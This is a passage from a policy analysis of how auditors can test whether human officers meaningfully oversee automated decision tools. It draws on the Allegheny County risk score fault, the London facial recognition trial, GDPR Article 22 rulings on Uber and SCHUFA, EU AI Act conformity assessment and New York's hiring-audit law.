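Sometimes a fault in a live system creates something close to a planted-error test. This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so staff had seen incorrect scores in some cases.

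De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases in which it was too low, but only around 30 per cent of the others. If staff had followed the displayed scores blindly, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not it was correct.

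The tool also marked the highest-risk cases as "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation in these cases. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases with this label and 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake, so the override rate was 34 per cent overall and 43 per cent for the mislabelled cases. Staff overrode the label more often when it was wrong, even though this took extra effort.

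This is good evidence because the staff were making real decisions and didn't know about the fault. But more than half of the wrong labels still led to an investigation. Staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest range. The recalculated score is what the tool should have displayed, not the truth about a child's safety, and a caller may give good reasons to investigate a family with a low score.

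De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff coped so well because they could still look at the original records, where the missing information was correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who start after a tool arrives may lack that experience, so an auditor should analyse their cases separately.

The housing office could use the same method whenever the software company corrects a fault. It would run the corrected version on old files and compare how often officers overrode the recommendations that change with how often they overrode those that stay the same. The office would need a log of the recommendations officers saw because it might not be able to reproduce them later, just as the Allegheny researchers could not reproduce the faulty scores.

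### Establishing the right answer

An auditor usually can't tell from the fault alone which recommendations were wrong. The best general method for finding out is blind re-review, in which experienced reviewers decide a random sample of old files again without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first officer's decision.

A simple random sample of 400 files would contain only about eight overrides, so the auditor should sample the two groups separately, for instance by taking all 200 overrides and 400 of the 9,800 accepted recommendations. Suppose the reviewers find that 130 of the overrides corrected a wrong recommendation, and that 15 of the 400 accepted recommendations were wrong. Scaled up to all 9,800 accepted recommendations, that is about 368 missed errors in the month. The hit rate is then 130 out of 498, or 26 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 18 to 37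 per cent. The officers are clearly doing better than chance, though they miss most of the errors. At six minutes a file, re-reviewing the 600 sampled files takes 60 hours.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and when wrong decisions are rare, even a few of these mistakes distort the result. If reviewers wrongly mark 2 per cent of the correct decisions as errors, about eight of the 15 "errors" in the accepted files will actually be correct decisions. The true hit rate would then be nearer 43 per cent. Two people should therefore review each file independently, with a third deciding where they disagree, which at least doubles the review hours. Reviewers from the same office may also share its habits, such as always counting a bonus as regular pay.

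To make the review blind, someone has to remove the officer's notes, the decision letter and any documents that arrived later. A blind review can be unfair to the officer, who may have learned something decisive by phone and not written it down, so the auditor should ask her about disputed cases before counting them as errors.

Appeals need no extra data collection, but they come from a small and unusual group. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. Suppose the housing office sends 4,000 refusals a month, 5 per cent of applicants appeal, and 80 of these 200 appeals succeed. The office can be sure of only 80 wrong refusals, or 2 per cent. If everyone who didn't appeal had also been wrongly refused, the figure would be 97 per cent. The 40 per cent success rate applies only to people who thought an appeal worthwhile and knew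 how to make one.

Members of the US Congress used appeals in this way to question PxDx. ProPublica reports that their letter to Cigna cited a different process, approval before treatment, in which about 80 per cent of certain denials were overturned. This figure is a reason to investigate PxDx, but it is not an estimate of PxDx's error rate.

The result of an appeal also depends on who decides it. One Cigna customer appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although the test had found one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer judged it necessary. An auditor who stopped collecting data after three months would have counted this denial as correct. Conversely, a successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake, because the applicant may have sent a document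 that the first officer never had.

Later outcomes are an incomplete test of a decision, even if they seem more objective, because the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can see. In Allegheny County, some cases had a displayed score of 11 to 15 that was too low. When staff investigated these cases, more than half led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases in that range. This supports the staff's judgement about the cases they chose to investigate, but it is no evidence about the families they decided not to investigate. In the housing office, later checks may show that some people who received aid were not entitled to it, but nobody checks the people the office refused.

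A decision can also change the outcome. The BBC reports that women rated at extreme risk in VioGén receive 24-hour police protection. If no attack follows, the assessment may have been too high, or the protection may have worked. An auditor who counted every case without an attack as a false alarm would record some prevented attacks as errors.

### Override rates as targets

An office that reports its override rate every month may set a target for it. Suppose the city decides that 2 per cent looks like rubber-stamping and requires 5 per cent. Officers who made 130 good overrides and 70 bad ones now need 300 more. If they choose these at random from the files they would have accepted, they will correct about 11 errors and create 289 new ones. Wrong decisions will rise from about 440 to about 718, although the higher override rate will make oversight look more active. In practice, officers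 would probably choose cases where an override matters least, such as a difference of one euro. That would do less harm, but it would make the override rate useless to an auditor.

An upper limit on overrides has the opposite effect. If managers treat overrides as a sign of slow or stubborn staff, officers will first give up the difficult ones, which take longest to justify. Officers can easily meet minimum review times by leaving one file open while working on another. Monthly scorecards like Cigna's, which show how fast people clear cases, can discourage thorough reviews even if no manager mentions them, although Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

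The office can still use override rates and review times to spot possible problems. If overrides fall by half after an update, or one officer approves 60 files in ten minutes, someone should re-review a sample from that period. Any target should apply to the results of these re-reviews. It should count both missed errors and wrongly overturned recommendations, so that officers can't meet it simply by overriding more or less often.

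## Evidence from interviews, observation and complaints

Auditors need to know whether officers have the authority, time, training and freedom from penalty to disagree with the housing tool at work. To find out, they have to talk to officers, watch them work, and ask the people whose cases the officers decide. Logs aren't enough, because an officer who has never overridden the tool may agree with it every time, or her manager may have told her to leave its recommendations alone, and the log would look the same. A planted-error test isn't enough either, because nobody punishes an officer for rejecting a recommendation in a test.

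### Questions for officers, managers and applicants

Officers can have formal authority to override a system and still be afraid to use it. The EDPS notes that operators may not override an output because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. Officers are often blamed more for wrongly overriding a tool's refusal than for wrongly accepting it, because when they accept it they can blame the tool.

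The EDPS checklist covers whether operators can halt the whole system without risk of reprisal, whether the task description explicitly mentions overriding, and whether operators have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while overseeing the system. An auditor can turn these points into questions, preferably about particular events, because operators may answer yes to "do you feel free to override?" out of politeness.

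| | Officer | Manager | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Tell me about the last refusal you changed. Whose approval did you need? | Which recommendations may an officer not change? | Could the person you spoke to change the decision? |
| Time | What do you skip on the last day of the month? | What happens if cases are still open at six o'clock? | Had the officer read your documents? |
| Training | Which payslips does the tool misread? | When did you last change the training, and why? | Could the officer explain the refusal? |
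| Freedom from penalty | What happened to the last colleague who overrode the tool and was wrong? | Do overrides come up in appraisals? | Did you worry that complaining would harm your case? |

Officers should answer alone and before their managers know the questions. The auditor can then check some of the answers. For example, if an officer remembers changing a refusal in March because of a bonus, the log should contain that override.

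Conflicting answers are also useful. Suppose the manager says that officers may override freely, but five of eight officers believe they need her approval. If the written policy supports the manager, the auditor can report that those five don't know their own authority, which matters because they act on what they believe.

Samples of this size can miss problems. If a manager has privately told four of the office's 20 officers not to override, an auditor who interviews eight officers at random has about a 10 per cent chance of meeting none of the four. If each of the four would admit it only half the time, the chance that she doesn't hear about the instruction rises to about 40 per cent. She can reduce that chance by choosing some people deliberately, such as officers who never override, staff on the late shift, and former employees, who have less to lose.

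### Watching a shift

People often describe their own routines poorly, so the auditor should also sit beside officers while they work. The most informative thing to watch is the order of an officer's steps. Her agreement with the recommendation is much stronger evidence of her own judgement if she reads the payslips and forms a view before looking at it than if she reads "refuse, 0.82" first and opens the file only to find a reason for it. The log may show the same documents and the same number of minutes in both cases.

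The auditor should also note interruptions, what the supervisor says when the queue grows, and whom an officer asks when she is unsure. Unofficial aids are worth asking about. For example, a handwritten list of applicants the tool "always gets wrong" shows that officers know about a fault that nobody has fixed.

Officers will work more carefully than usual during a visit. As in a planted-error test, the auditor can estimate the difference by comparing their review times during the visit with those in the log. An officer who skips the payslips with an auditor beside her very probably skips them when she is alone, so bad practice seen during a visit is much stronger evidence of how officers usually work than good practice is.

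### Observing police facial recognition in London

The best-known observational study of overseers is the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list and alerts officers to possible matches. Fussey and Murray attended six deployments, sat in the control rooms, joined officers on the street and went to briefings and debriefings.

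Fussey and Murray could analyse 42 alerts. Officers judged 16 of them not credible and took no action. They decided to stop people in the other 26 cases, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one. Fussey and Murray could therefore confirm only eight of the 42 matches, or 19 per cent.

The officers rejected more than a third of the alerts, but nobody checked whether those 16 alerts really were false matches. Even if they all were, the officers caught 16 of at least 30 false matches, or 53 per cent at most. The sample is also small, so the 64 per cent share of wrong stops has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 43 to 80 per cent.

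The police preferred to measure errors against all the faces the cameras scanned, which gave a rate of about one in 1,000. That rate matters to the crowd, but it doesn't measure how well officers judged the alerts they received.

Fussey and Murray observed in person a presumption in favour of intervening, which the counts could not show. Officers on the street sometimes moved towards a person before their colleagues in the control room had finished comparing the images. Officially, a human checked every match before anyone acted, and a log with only the alert and the stop would have been consistent with that account.

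Later deployments produced far fewer false alerts. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported scanning over three million faces and receiving just over 2,000 alerts, of which ten were false. The software and its settings had changed since the trials, so this is good evidence that the matches improved. Officers had only ten false alerts to reject, so the figures are not evidence that they became better at rejecting them. The figures also come from the police, whereas the 2019 counts came from outside observers. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. That is too few cases to measure a racial disparity, but it justifies investigating whether there is one.

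In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge after a false match. He says they kept him for almost half an hour and asked for his fingerprints although he had shown them identity documents. If his account is right, the officers trusted the match more than his documents, something the totals do not show.

### Article 22 and the claimed human decision-maker

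An applicant's rights also depend on whether a human really decides. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

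Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that says a human decides is also saying that the article doesn't apply. If no human really decides, nobody has examined the applicant's case, and she also seems to have no right to demand that somebody does.

Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Whether this happens depends on how the workplace operates, so auditors usually establish it through interviews and observation.

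### How courts tested the claim

Uber drivers in the UK and Portugal sued Uber in the Dutch courts after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that at least two employees on a specialist team had to agree before the company permanently deactivated an account. The first court accepted this, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the employees' reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

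The judges relied on what had happened to the drivers and on what Uber failed to show. Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before deactivating them, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. It also had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had. The deactivations affected the drivers significantly because they lost their income from the platform. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber had told the drivers the decisions were final, with no possibility of reactivation.

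The first court and the appeal court heard much the same description of the review process, but the appeal judges wanted more than a description. An auditor should likewise require the office to provide evidence for the claim that "two people check every case", starting with who those people are, what they can see and when they last disagreed with the software.

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a negative score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its score was only a preparatory step and that the bank made the decision.

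The EU's Court of Justice disagreed. It relied on three facts from the German court that had referred the case: SCHUFA produced the score automatically, the score estimated the applicant's future ability to pay, and a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, Article 22 can therefore apply even when a human takes the final decision.

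The judges also pointed to a gap in protection that would arise if only the bank were treated as having made the decision. The woman could then have asked SCHUFA for very little, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

The Amsterdam court examined the quality of the review, while the Luxembourg court examined how far the outcome depended on the score. An auditor of the housing office should look at both, because officers who nearly always agree with the tool may be drawing strongly on it or reaching the same answers on their own. The SCHUFA judgment gives no method for telling these apart, and watching a few shifts is probably the easiest way to try.

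In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. This case was easier than the 2023 one because the authority did not have to decide how much review is enough. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber disputes ever automating permanent deactivations and plans to appeal.

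### Regulators' tests of meaningful involvement

The EDPS proposes that deployers presume a system operates autonomously when its operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and organise oversight accordingly. It presents this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. In the housing office's case, the city would have to show that its officers exercise judgement, and couldn't assume it just because they click the button.

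The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, after consulting on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March. The guidance groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors have to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. An auditor can therefore check whether assessors have access to those other factors. A housing officer who sees only the figures the tool has processed can check its arithmetic but can't learn that the applicant lost her job last week.

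The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised in October 2024 that agencies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they have examined and addressed the risk of discrimination, repeat the examination periodically, and have people assess the selected cases with meaningful intervention. An agency whose reviewers only rubber-stamp the selection would therefore lack a legal basis as well as a safeguard. The authority has since referred to its guidance in a letter asking the Dutch tax administration for a plan on risk selection.

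On 5 February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which are more permissive and rely on safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Most automated decisions are no longer prohibited, so organisations have less reason to invent a human decision-maker. But the safeguards, such as the right to contest a decision, still apply only to solely automated decisions, so the paradox remains.

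The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO planned to issue the final text over the summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, will probably not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Anyone who uses the guidance as a criterion should check which version is current.

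In 2024 the ICO also reported on audits of companies that develop AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed gender or ethnicity from names. In 2026 the ICO spoke to over 30 employers that use such tools. They often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many had described their tools as mere decision support.

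The thirty employers agreed to talk to a regulator, so they are not a random sample and may well be more careful than the rest. If so, the finding understates the problem. The finding also shows why an auditor can't rely on the provider's audit alone, because the same tool may support decisions at one employer and make them at another. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reduces the test to whether a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. That is a good minimum, but an officer who has only forty seconds for each case would still pass it.

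### What affected persons know: the HUDERIA method

Applicants know things that officers don't, such as whether anyone phoned them and what the refusal cost them. HUDERIA, a non-binding method that a Council of Europe committee adopted in November 2024, makes asking them part of the assessment. It is a way to assess the effects of an AI system on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has four parts:

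- **Context-based risk analysis.** The assessors gather information about the system and its setting, and decide whether it needs a full assessment.
- **Stakeholder engagement.** They identify who may be affected, consider how their own position limits what they see, and choose how to involve people.
- **Risk and impact assessment.** They judge how likely each harm is, how serious it would be, how many people it would reach and how far anyone could reverse it.
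- **Mitigation plan.** They decide how to avoid or reduce the harms and how people can obtain a remedy.

In the housing office, the third part would distinguish between two wrong refusals that look identical in the log. A late payment may undo the harm to an applicant who lives with her parents, but it won't get the flat back for one who has already received an eviction notice. The officers may not know each applicant's situation, so the assessors have to ask applicants or the advice centres that help them.

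HUDERIA sets no pass mark and doesn't measure whether officers catch errors. It is mainly useful to an auditor for identifying which errors matter most, and so which ones to plant in a test and which complaints to follow to the end. An office can also hold one poorly attended meeting and call it stakeholder engagement, so the auditor should ask what the office changed because of what people said.

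### Testing a complaint route

A complaint route fails if any step fails. A tester can check the whole route by filing complaints for invented applicants whose files contain known mistakes, working in a copy of the system or with staff who have agreed to take part. Some files should contain correct refusals, because otherwise a route where every complaint is granted without being examined would pass the test. The tester files complaints online, by phone, on paper and in person, and records who handles each one and how long they spend on it.

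The last column shows what might happen to 100 wrongly refused applicants:

| Step | What the tester checks | Applicants remaining |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | The letter arrives, and says how and by when to complain | 90 |
| Recognition | The applicant can tell from the letter what is wrong | 63 |
| Filing | She can complain in time, without a computer or a lawyer if necessary | 38 |
| Review | Someone with authority examines the file and the new evidence | 30 |
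| Changed decision | The grant reaches the payment system and covers the missed months | 27 |

No step loses more than 40 per cent of the people who reach it, yet 73 of the 100 never get the aid. The test with invented applicants can measure the last two steps well. The middle steps have to be tested with real people, because the tester already knows where the mistake is and how to fill in the form.

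The tester should look most closely at the review step. If the reviewer only reruns the tool, it will repeat the mistake and the office will count the result as a second opinion. The tester should therefore include errors that only a person could resolve, such as one involving a bonus that the employer explains in a letter. She should also check whether the complaint goes back to the officer who made the decision.

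A complaint route can produce the right decision too late to help. If the office takes ten weeks to answer and the landlord gives notice after eight, the applicant wins her complaint after losing the flat. An office that can't work faster could pay provisionally in urgent cases.

The EDPS also wants feedback from affected people to lead to changes in the system. An auditor can check this by asking the office to name one fault it fixed in the tool because of a complaint, since correcting only the complainant's file leaves the next applicant with the same problem.

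Complaints to outside bodies can also be slow to bring results. More than 170 Uber drivers complained through a French human rights association in 2020, and the fine for the automated deactivations came six years later. In Britain, critics accused the ICO in June 2026 of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

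Most people never complain, so the auditor should write to a random sample of all refused applicants. Suppose she writes to 200 and 60 reply, of whom 12 describe a mistake they never reported. The true number in the sample could be anywhere from 12 to 152, because any of the 140 who didn't answer could also have an unreported mistake. Many of them may have moved since they lost their flat. Phone calls and home visits would narrow the range, and tenants' associations and homeless shelters may know people whom the office's letters no longer reach.

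## Who sets the criteria and who carries out the audit

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which shows whether they meet the legal requirements. In most cases the provider carries out the assessment itself, so most of these systems can enter the European market without any outside examination. An outside auditor needs a law or a contract to get access, and often depends on a standards body to define what counts as good enough.

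### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The procedure depends on the type of system. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III assess themselves, a procedure the Act calls "internal control". Those points cover areas such as education, employment and essential public services, so they include the housing tool.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks its design and development process. The documentation must include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs, so the software company would both write this assessment and decide whether it was good enough. The company could run a planted-error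 test with officers, but the procedure doesn't explicitly require one.

Providers of biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III) may need a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute, may choose between internal control and a notified body. If it has applied them only in part, or neither exists, it must use a notified body. So makers of face recognition systems need an outside assessor while the European standards are unfinished, but may be able to do without one once the standards are in place.

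The market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act once systems are on the market, acts as the notified body when a biometric system is meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions.

For products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the provider follows that legislation's assessment procedure, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements. An outside body that examines a diagnostic device would therefore also examine whether a doctor can override it. Under the Digital Omnibus text (Council of the EU, 2026), a product doesn't need an outside assessment merely because it contains high-risk AI. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. To do so for a product that contains high-risk AI, they must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover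 all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Outside assessors may be scarce at first. The Omnibus gives existing product assessors 18 months from its entry into force to apply for designation under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists that date as 27 July 2026, so the deadline is in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for products apply. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, thinks designation procedures might start in early 2027, which would leave less than two years for both designation and assessment. Its members would benefit from an easier procedure, but the dates support its concern about timing.

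Some systems will not need an assessment for years. According to the Council of the EU, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling the same model without certification as long as the design stays unchanged. The Act's original text sets a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which would include the housing tool.

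A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the company changed the tool so that every override needed a supervisor's approval, this would arguably qualify. But the housing office could cut the time per case from six minutes to forty seconds without changing the tool. That wouldn't trigger a new assessment, even though it would probably damage oversight far more.

The Commission may extend outside assessment to systems like the housing tool. It must first consider how well internal control protects safety and fundamental rights, and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will need evidence from outside the providers to judge internal control, because a provider has no reason to report a fault that its self-assessment missed.

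### Access to the system, the logs and the staff

Several bodies could examine human oversight, but they would see different parts of it:

| Examiner | When it examines the system | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Before sale and after a substantial modification | Its own tool and records; the office's logs and officers only if the office agrees |
| Notified body | Before sale and in later audits, for some biometric systems and products | The provider's documents, data sets and premises; the trained model as a last resort |
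| Market surveillance authority | After the system is on the market | The provider's documents and data sets; source code under two conditions; inspections |
| AI Office (part of the Commission) | When it supervises the provider | The provider's premises and records, and explanations from its staff |
| Bodies that protect fundamental rights | When their legal task requires it | Documents, through the market surveillance authority |

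Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, notified bodies can demand further evidence or tests if the provider's documents aren't convincing, and must carry out their own tests if the provider's are inadequate. Because human oversight is one of the requirements they assess, they could presumably ask for a planted-error test with people who resemble the eventual overseers. But the annex gives them access only to the provider's premises and doesn't mention deployers' logs or officers. They could therefore discover that a face recognition system has a confusing screen, but probably couldn't tell whether a particular police station gives its officers time to read it.

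Market surveillance authorities can look further. The European Commission's *Article 74* applies the EU's general rules on market surveillance, including inspections, to everyone the AI Act regulates, and the Act regulates deployers as well as providers. An authority could therefore examine the housing office, which must keep any of the tool's logs it controls for at least six months. The authority can see source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and tests based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient. Source code would be of limited help in auditing human oversight, because it can show how an override works but not why officers never use it.

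The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. Its inspectors may enter the company's premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors. Its exclusive responsibility covers deployers only if they belong to the same company group as the provider. If the software company had built the housing tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the company and a national authority would supervise the city. If officers then missed an error because of both an unclear screen and a strict time limit, each supervisor would need the other's evidence to see the whole cause. The Omnibus requires them to cooperate, which should make it easier to get that evidence.

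An equality body that suspects discrimination can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. If these aren't enough, Article 77 of the Act lets it ask the authority to organise a test "through technical means". This wording clearly covers changing the names or postcodes in test files, but it is less clear whether it covers testing the officers.

Public bodies that use high-risk systems, such as the city, must write their own assessment of the impact on fundamental rights, describe how they have arranged human oversight, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The authority could use these descriptions to choose which offices to inspect, for instance by starting with those that give no figures for review times.

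### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and the city's experience shows how easily such a requirement can fail. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which score or rank candidates for a job or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates that the tool is in use.

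The audit required by Local Law 144 calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of white candidates and 25 per cent of Black candidates, the impact ratio for Black candidates is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish this result and still comply, although it might be breaking anti-discrimination law. The audit doesn't examine whether recruiters can recognise and correct a bad score.

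Human involvement matters only for deciding whether the law applies. The law covers a tool if it "substantially" assists or replaces discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by claiming that recruiters give the tool's output and the interview equal weight.

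Such a claim can match the employer's written policy and still be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people apply and recruiters interview the 100 with the highest scores. The policy gives the score and the interview equal weight, but the employer rejects the other 900 on the score alone. An auditor would quickly notice this in the applicant records, but no auditor sees them if the employer has already concluded that the law doesn't apply.

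In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested how visible compliance was to outsiders. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers for which they found no audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their recruiters keep enough discretion for the law not to apply. Wright and colleagues' main point is that outsiders can't tell these employers from those that ignore the law.

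The city's enforcement agency also had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to a newsletter from the State Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies in New York State, had examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective.

Some of the failures were basic. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reached a very different conclusion from the same audits, finding at least 17 potential instances. One company can account for several of these, so fewer than 17 companies may have been involved. The agency had not used its own enforcement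 workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The agency has agreed to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. This could show how recruiters actually use the scores, provided the agency also visits employers who say they are not covered.

The AI Act handles this problem somewhat better. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must document its reasons and register the system, so authorities at least know which systems to check.

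### Illinois and California

Two American measures from 2026 concern audits at a different level. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors.

Neither an audit of the model's developer nor a registry of auditors would do much for an applicant in a housing office. An audit of the company that trained a model would not normally cover the city officers who use it, even if the audit examined how the company's own staff supervise the model. A registry could help the city find an auditor, but the city would still have to decide what the auditor should examine.

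### Should standards bodies define respect for rights?

Because Article 14 sets no thresholds, the people who write the technical standards may end up deciding how much protection applicants get. If a standard required overseers to catch 80 per cent of wrong recommendations, raising that to 90 per cent would halve the number of missed errors but might require many more officers. Whoever sets the figure is therefore weighing some families' rent against the city's wage bill, even if the decision looks purely technical.

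In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that, under this arrangement, much of the real rule-making would be done by standards bodies, which are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights. Companies can pay experts to attend meetings for years, while consumer and rights groups often can't. In a 2023 report on technical standard-setting, the UN human rights office also raised concerns about industry influence and the obstacles that keep others from taking part.

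The price of standards is another obstacle, for instance for a tenants' association that wants to comment on the draft standard on human oversight. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about toy safety that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The ruling should help the association get access to a standard once it is harmonised, but by then it is too late to influence the text.

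Defenders of standards bodies argue that somebody has to turn words like "effectively" into requirements a company can build to and an auditor can check, and that few legislators know how to design a planted-error test. Common standards also spare a company that sells in ten countries from satisfying ten authorities with different interpretations. These are good reasons to have technical standards, but not reasons to let the people writing them also decide how many errors are acceptable. Expertise is also in short supply. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission's representatives blamed the long delays to the AI Act standards largely on a shortage of technical experts.

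The standards bodies have tried to widen participation. JTC 21, the CEN/CENELEC committee responsible for these standards, has a task group on inclusiveness that surveyed participants about matters such as gender, the interests they represent and their familiarity with fundamental rights, and then proposed improvements. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, says it attended along with consumer, equality and children's rights organisations. ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also supported broader participation in a joint statement issued in Seoul in December 2025.

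A list of organisations doesn't show how much influence each has. ETUC also counts an association of small businesses as civil society, although its members may well want lighter requirements, as larger companies do. It would be more informative to know how many of the 200 participants came from industry and how often the committee accepted amendments from the others.

People outside the committee can comment during the public enquiry, even if they don't belong to a national standards body. But drafts are confidential until then, and the committee has set strict time limits for handling comments. By the time a tenants' association sees the draft, the experts may have spent years on its structure. The association could probably still get a definition changed, but it would be unlikely to get a missing subject added, such as the complaint route.

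CEN/CENELEC are also working on a standard for conformity assessments, so they may shape the procedure as well as the criteria. *Article 31 Requirements relating to notified bodies* requires these bodies to take part in European standards organisations, be represented there or at least keep up with the relevant standards. Their experience can make a standard easier to test against, but they may also favour requirements that take little effort to check, such as a documented training course.

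A sensible division would leave the method to standards bodies and the acceptable level of harm to a public authority. A standard could specify how many files a planted-error test needs, who may take part and how to report the uncertainty. The legislator or the responsible authority would then set the minimum hit rate for housing aid after a public debate. Public bodies can set exact figures, as governments did when they adopted the ten-second warning period for automated lane keeping through the United Nations. Setting figures for AI would be slower, since housing aid, hiring and border control would each need their own.

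### Who pays, who chooses the sample and who publishes

Notified bodies must be independent of the provider and of other operators with an economic interest in the system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 31*. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the article adds the provider's competitors. But under the normal procedure, the provider chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so a body that depends on the provider for future work has a reason not to disappoint it. The provider must declare that it hasn't submitted the same application to another body, which makes it harder to try several and choose the most lenient.

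For systems under the AI Office that need an outside assessment, the Omnibus instead has the Commission entrust the work to a notified body. The provider pays that body directly but can't simply hire someone else next time, so an assessor who finds serious faults risks less.

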